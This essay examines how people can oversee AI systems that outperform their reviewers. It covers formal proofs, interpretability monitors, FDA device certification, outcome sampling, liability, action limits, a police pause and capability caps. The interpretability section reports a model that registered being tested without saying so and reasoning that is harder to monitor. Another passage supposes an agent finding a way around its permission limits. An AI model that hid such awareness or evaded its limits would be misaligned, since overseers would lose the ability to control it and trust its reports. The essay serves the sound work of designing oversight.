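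In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule gives positions for three switches, at least one of which must be in its given position. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* above zero for which every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about 2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)) steps. This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no such constant exists.

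Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent "completely unreadable", as Xu (2026) reported in *China Science Daily*, and experts helped prepare a clearer one before publication. But OpenAI had also supplied a Lean proof. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read its formal statement but did not judge the proof itself. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he confirms that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker limit on the number of steps that still refutes the hypothesis. A person still has to check the formal statement, but this is much less work than following the proof.

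Szeider also calculated that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the published algorithm tries every possibility. So although the theorem is true, the algorithm doesn't yet help anyone solve a real puzzle faster. Checking the proof in Lean can't show this, because the formal statement doesn't cover practical speed.

The main risk with machine-checked proofs is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) expresses more concern about people or models translating a theorem into Lean incorrectly than about bugs in Lean. It links to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation did not match the ordinary-language proof. If the formal statement still matches the intended theorem, the theorem stands, but the ordinary-language proof remains unchecked.

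Reading statements is also quicker than reading proofs. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a model-written Lean proof of each result. The results fill 249 pages, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). As noze points out, someone still has to read each formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

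### Why most decisions have nothing to prove

In *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, OpenAI says that mathematics is a clear test of reasoning because "the problems are precise, potential proofs can be checked". Whether a diagnosis is true depends on the patient's body, so definitions alone can't prove that a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia rather than a tumour. The proof checker Lean could verify that a guideline recommends an antibiotic for a patient with certain symptoms, but it couldn't detect that a nurse had recorded those symptoms in the wrong patient's notes.

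Part of a benefits decision can be checked by formal proof. If the rules exclude anyone with savings above £16,000, a programmer could write that rule in Lean and prove that the office's software applies it correctly to every possible input. The proof would not show whether the money in a claimant's account belongs to the claimant or to an elderly parent. If the rules also excuse a missed appointment for a "good reason", the programmer has no precise definition to write down, and inventing one would change the law.

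Even precise ideas can be laborious to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step in a well-known proof that is so obvious the author once left it out, but very complicated to express in Lean. AI is reducing this work, and according to the post, OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of a result of this kind. But easier formalisation won't supply a missing fact or settle what counts as a good reason. An agency can use proofs to check its calculations and reserve its reviewers for the facts and exceptions.

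### Monitoring a model's internal activity

Another kind of check examines a model's internal processing instead of its answer. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers that people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates these numbers into words. One module turns the numbers into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry much of the original information.

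The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so a plausible description can be wrong. The researchers therefore confirmed important findings with other methods. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output, so a reviewer who read only the output would have missed them.

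Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has since moved away from trying to explain them completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

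One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A reliable monitor of this kind could show a doctor that a model's stated reason did not produce its recommendation. It would be less useful against ordinary mistakes. If a model misreads a scan, an accurate translation of its internal activity will contain the same misreading, and the doctor will still need another way to discover the error.

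## Approving, monitoring and limiting the system instead of reviewing each case

A mistake that gets past the reviewer, a second model and any monitor of the model's internal activity will reach the patient or claimant. An organisation can prepare for this by asking people to judge the system as a whole instead of each case. It can decide beforehand whether to use the system, count what goes wrong afterwards, make somebody pay for the harm, or restrict what the system can do. These arrangements still depend on human judgement, but people usually have more time for it than a reviewer has for one case.

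| Arrangement | Who judges | What they must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional oversight | The agency, then the public or its representatives | Tell whether the evidence for the tool is sound |
| Certification | A regulator, relying on expert markers | Set a realistic test and mark it correctly |
| Outcome monitoring | Analysts | Recognise bad outcomes and connect them to the system |
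| Liability | Courts | Establish afterwards that an output was wrong and caused harm |
| Limits on actions | Whoever sets the permissions | Foresee which actions could do serious damage |
| A pause on use | An independent body | Decide when the evidence is good enough |
| Limits on capability | AI companies and governments | Measure capability and judge the safeguards |

### Institutional oversight

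Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify it in a written report. It begins with "red lines", which rule out some uses however accurate the tool is. Green gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. If no red line applies, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests on the task in question and is open to inspection, and higher stakes demand stronger evidence. The two answers suggest who should decide:

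| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm | Mainly people, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Green warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse when a trustworthy algorithm makes a routine decision. Where people and the algorithm work together, the agency must show that the combination improves decisions and that staff can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests quick online experiments with lay people to find problems, then laboratory experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency must also plan how to monitor staff overrides after it adopts the tool.

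In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides whether the agency may go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required something similar for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report on each technology, and the council discusses it at an open meeting, then approves or rejects the technology. State and federal agencies could use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

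This process makes it harder for leaders to blame their staff. Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If the department had had to defend that error rate publicly before using the system, it could hardly have blamed the arrest on one detective.

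A city councillor has to recognise a weak study, but doesn't have to predict crime better than the algorithm. Publishing the report helps, because a statistician or a campaign group can point out if the agency tested its tool on the wrong population. Green accepts that strong public participation "remains an open challenge".

A more serious objection is that the burden of proof falls only on the algorithm. People keep making the decisions while the agency gathers evidence, and nobody tests how well they decide. Most judges in the bail study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a long approval process could keep the worse decision maker in place. Green replies, correctly, that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms, but those reforms also take time. A fairer rule would require the agency to report the error rate of its existing decisions alongside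 the algorithm's.

Green's grid also assumes that algorithms follow predetermined rules and so can't respond to unusual circumstances. Language models can respond to them, so the main reason to leave exceptions to officials is now that officials have the legal authority to make them.

### Certifying medical devices that use generative AI

A regulator can also test a system before anyone sells it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, describes how the agency might do this. It covers only software that counts as a medical device. Some decision-support tools fall outside that definition, partly because a clinician can review their advice. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes.

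The FDA is considering rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts. In increasing order, it can give information, direct someone to do something, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, relays the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive.

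This scheme still relies on the capability assumption. The FDA sensibly says that functions for patients may rank as more consequential because patients can't check the output. But a device that acts under a clinician's supervision ranks as less risky than one that acts alone. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this is because wrong outputs become more likely to cause harm as oversight decreases. If the supervising clinicians approve nearly everything, though, the supervised device is about as dangerous as the autonomous one and should need about as much evidence.

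The FDA is considering a "competency-based approach", loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, to decide whether a device is good enough. It has usually tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that for generative AI, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical". People who examine medical students have the same problem, because they can't test a student on every patient the student will meet.

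The device would first go through benchmark tests in up to ten areas, depending on its use and risk. For example, testers might check whether it recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, gets doses right for patients with poor kidney function, and gives the same answer when they reword the question. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, as would false reassurance. One area includes whether how the device communicates encourages automation bias, so the agency would test the device's effect on the reader as well as its answers.

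The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on past patients' records, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. It could also use actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements on real cases, or a full prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

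According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the manufacturer would set much of its device's examination in advance, including the scope, scoring rubrics, expert graders and pass mark. The graders would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice".

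Marking a test is easier than supervising the device at work, because experts can take as long as they need and discuss difficult cases. But the marking still fails if the device becomes better than the experts. Suppose a panel's consensus is right 95 per cent of the time and a device is right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the panel's answers are used to mark questions with many possible answers, the device would score only about 93 per cent (0.98 × 0.95). A device that was right 95 per cent of the time but shared all the panel's mistakes would score 100 per cent. Examiners can avoid this problem by using old cases in which a later scan or operation revealed the answer, if such cases exist.

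The comparison with doctors is also doubtful. An examiner can infer a lot from a student's answers because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can calculate a difficult dose, for example, can usually read the label. Models' skills are more uneven, as Google's test of easy questions showed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to test specific tasks instead of "competency", partly because that word suggests a general, human-like ability. The ten areas partly meet this request, but testing a device in each still covers only a few of the situations in which it will be used.

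The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The Chamber also supports the two scales, but wants objective criteria for placing devices on them. It argues that if a small difference in rating brought much heavier requirements, manufacturers would design their products around the boundary instead of the real risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

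The Chamber also wants the rating to reflect whether a person reviews the output before the clinical decision, and how qualified that person is. A manufacturer could then lower a product's rating by adding a reviewer. The FDA could reasonably agree to this on the condition that the manufacturer measures how many of the device's errors such reviewers catch.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a different concern among some lawyers, who doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that qualifies the way a doctor does doesn't clearly fall under either.

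This approach has little track record. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics counts one generative AI device, made by UpDoc and cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model to handle the conversation around a fixed protocol. They may disagree only about whether such a product is a generative AI device.

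Governments can also have outsiders examine the company that develops a model. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor doesn't need to outperform a company's models to find out whether the company ran the safety tests it promised. But a company can faithfully follow inadequate procedures, so the standard the auditor applies limits how useful the audit is.

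### Monitoring outcomes

Testing a device before sale misses faults that appear only in ordinary use. The FDA is therefore considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check for a gradual decline in performance. Innolitics, which sells this kind of work, favours the exchange because a study before launch covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz doubts that the FDA will make the exchange, because it has offered a similar one for other devices and then been reluctant to make it.

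A pilot programme called TEMPO already lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

A health service could also move from full review to sampling in stages. Suppose it lets software renew repeat prescriptions. Doctors check the first 300 renewals before the patients receive their drugs, find no serious errors, and from then on check only one renewal in 20. Those 300 clean cases show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1 per cent (3/300). If the software then renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, up to 1,000 of them could contain a serious error. The doctors would need about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

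Detecting a change for the worse takes even more checking. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, and an update to the model doubles that rate. In a sample of 10,000 renewals, the doctors would expect to find about ten errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one, but either count could be higher or lower by chance. If the service investigates whenever it finds 16 or more errors, it will have a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time and detect the doubling about 84 per cent of the time. At five minutes a case, checking the sample takes more than 800 hours.

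That calculation assumes the doctors recognise every error. If they recognise only half, they would expect to find five errors at the old rate and ten at the new one. To keep false alarms below 5 per cent, the service would have to wait for ten errors before raising an alarm, and it would then detect the doubling only 54 per cent of the time. Sampled review still relies on the capability assumption, although doctors who check one case in 20 can spend much longer on each.

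Counting outcomes depends much less on people being able to out-reason the system. Hospital staff can notice that more patients are arriving with internal bleeding without knowing how the software chose their doses. But this method needs a larger sample, because most errors do no visible harm. If one serious error in ten puts a patient in hospital, the service needs ten times as many renewals to count as many admissions as it would have counted errors, and admissions with other causes will obscure the pattern. Few hospitals are large enough to do this alone, so most would have to pool their records.

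The method is weakest when the outcome takes years to appear. Suppose screening software misses some early tumours that cause symptoms about three years later, and the supplier replaces the model every six months. By the time the hospital learns how the original model performed, the supplier will have released about six newer ones.

The hospital can get an earlier answer by keeping scans from three or more years ago, along with records of what later happened to the patients, and testing each new version of the model on them before using it. The supplier must not have trained the model on those scans, and the results may not apply if the scanners or the patients have changed. Such archives also lack outcomes that a past decision prevented anyone from seeing, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan.

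Even quick monitoring finds a problem only after it has affected people. If the health service samples one renewal in 20, it will have issued 200,000 prescriptions by the time it has a sample of 10,000. At the doubled rate, about 200 more of those prescriptions would contain a serious error than at the old rate. The service can reduce this number by running the update in shadow first, or by giving it to a few clinics before the rest. But waiting for a pattern of failures is too dangerous where a single one would be catastrophic.

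### Making the developer liable

Monitoring also has to be someone's responsibility. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that many questions remain about who must keep a system's performance from degrading. Owens thinks vendors should, but says "that's not always happening".

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance. The groups argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them.

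The argument fits the evidence on reviewers. A doctor sees one output at a time and can't alter the model, while its developer can test it on thousands of cases and correct a fault for every hospital at once. If the law makes doctors pay for errors that few of them could recognise, it won't prevent many of those errors. The doctor would be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, and the developer would have less reason to improve the product. Providers would benefit from this conclusion because it would move costs away from them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

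The best argument against holding developers liable is that they don't control how people use their products. A hospital may use a tool designed for adults on children, or fail to install an update. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking a drug and not enter that into the tool. If the developer pays regardless, the hospital and the doctor have less reason to prevent mistakes that only they can prevent. Developers may also raise their prices to cover the risk, or withdraw useful tools to avoid it.

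A court could answer much of this by dividing responsibility according to what each party controls. The developer would be liable for wrong outputs when a hospital used the product as described, the hospital for using it in other ways, and the doctor for ignoring facts the software never had. Owens suggests a similar division, in which vendors supply products that keep working and hospitals vet them and use them responsibly.

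A device manufacturer often builds its product on another company's language model, which that company can change without asking. The FDA would still require the manufacturer to show that the finished device is safe. It has suggested that model suppliers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information in a "master file", including any commitment to notify customers of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any device. Because the manufacturer is responsible for the supplier's changes, it needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of them or keep the old version available.

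Courts judge after the event, when the correct diagnosis may be obvious, but the patient must still discover the error and prove that it caused the harm. This is difficult if a summary left something out. Suppose the average harmful error costs a patient £100,000, but only one patient in ten finds out and wins compensation. The developer then pays £10,000 per error on average, and has too little reason to prevent the errors that go uncompensated. Liability works best alongside monitoring, which can expose harms that individual patients would never trace to the software.

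### Limiting what the system may do

An organisation can also limit the damage a mistake could do, so that catching every mistake matters less. Such limits suit agents, which act through accounts that somebody has to set up. For example, a company could give an agent that orders office supplies an account that can buy only from approved shops, with a cap of £200 an order and £1,000 a day. The bank refuses anything above those amounts, so however badly the agent reasons, it can't spend more than £1,000 before somebody reads the day's statement.

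The bank has to enforce the cap, because the model might not follow an instruction to spend no more than £1,000 a day. Fifty agents with the same cap could spend £50,000 a day between them, so the company also needs a cap on their total spending.

Making actions reversible gives people time to notice a mistake. When an agent deletes a file, for instance, the software can keep a hidden copy for 30 days. Delaying each email lets someone cancel it, but nobody can undo the disclosure once a customer has read a confidential message. One of the FDA's benchmarks for agents is whether they stop for a human check before irreversible actions. If other actions need no approval, people may receive few enough approval requests to read them properly.

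The person who sets the limits has to foresee which permissions could cause serious harm, alone or in combination, but doesn't have to out-reason the agent on each action. An agent that is better than the company's engineers at finding flaws in software might also find a way around the limits, so it is safest to withhold a permission entirely. An agent without the password to the payroll system is much less likely to misuse that system than one that has the password and has been told to leave the system alone.

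Useful permissions are often dangerous. An agent that can't change the live database can't repair it, so managers will be under pressure to loosen limits that slow the work. Limits on actions also do little to prevent harm from bad advice. A system that only recommends treatments needs no permission to spend or delete anything, but a patient can still die if the doctor follows a bad recommendation.

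### Narrow tools and a pause on police use

Another way to limit a system is to choose one that does less. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool instead of a general-purpose model wherever they have the data and expertise to build the narrow tool, and record their reasons when they choose the general-purpose model. For example, a force might use software that only matches number plates and adjust its procedures to the software's known error rate.

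Relins and Birks would apply the stricter standard to anything built on a general-purpose model, however narrow the finished product looks. If a language model extracts names from statements and passes them to a simple database, its mistakes affect everything that follows. This warning is useful, but the rule seems too strict for some tasks. If a general-purpose model only sorts calls into five categories, a force can test it on past calls sorted by experts, as it would test a narrow tool, provided the supplier doesn't change the model afterwards. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools also have a poor record in criminal justice, so a force should compare both kinds of tool on the actual task where it can.

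They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to test them on particular policing tasks and have enough findings to describe how the models behave. They argue that once a force has spent money on a system, come to depend on it and promised savings, the force will find it very hard to act on a bad test result.

A body independent of vendors, police and government would decide when the evidence was sufficient. It would need technical experts, who are scarce, and the power to refuse a use or suspend it when a model changed. It would also publish its methods and reasoning so that outsiders could check them. Relins and Birks say no country has such a body, though they see partial precedents in the EU's AI Act and in national AI safety institutes.

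Researchers could still collect evidence for ending the pause, because it covers only operational use. They could run models on closed cases, or on live ones without letting the output affect decisions, and compare the results with what officers did. They would learn less about how officers behave when a real decision depends on the output, so the last stage of testing would probably have to be a limited trial.

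A better objection to a pause is that victims may wait longer for help while a tool that could cut officers' paperwork goes unused. A pause may also be difficult to enforce. Relins and Birks note that public servants have adopted these models on their own initiative as well as through official programmes. An officer who can't use an approved tool may paste a statement into a private account. The case for a pause is strongest for uses such as intelligence assessments and decisions about a child's safety, where errors are both serious and hard to see, and weaker for drafting a routine letter that the officer already knows how to write.

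Relins and Birks call the condition for ending the pause "concrete and achievable", but they don't say what error rate would be acceptable. The body should set a figure for each task before it sees the results. Without one, it could approve a tool under political pressure or keep asking for more evidence indefinitely.

### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

Some proposals would limit AI itself so that people can still oversee it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

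Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and the passage has *N* words, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

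A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in four, and a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct word a probability of one in two. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so the model can become much better at programming without becoming better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity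 limit could keep improving its model this way.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether people can check a model's work. A doctor who can spot a wrong diagnosis may be bad at predicting the next word of a stranger's email. A limit designed to preserve oversight could instead be based on the share of errors deliberately planted in a model's work that qualified reviewers catch on important tasks. This would cost far more to measure, and companies might plant errors that are easy to catch, but it would measure the ability the limit is supposed to protect.

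Even with a better measure, a company that stops at the limit may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a voluntary agreement doesn't bind companies that never joined. Governments could make a limit compulsory, but if only one country did so, the work might just move elsewhere.

Britain is seeking an international agreement based on broader principles than a capability limit. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

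Disclosure and independent checks could be valuable even where models are better than the people overseeing them. The promise of human oversight is less certain to help, because governments could sign it and then meet it with review clauses like those they already have, which seldom require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. A useful compact would need to require that evidence.

Even a strict limit on future models would not restore the checks that have already failed, such as approving an agent's commands or reviewing a diagnosis from software that outperforms the doctor. To restore them by limiting capability, governments would have to withdraw models that people already use, and patients would lose some accurate diagnoses along with the errors.
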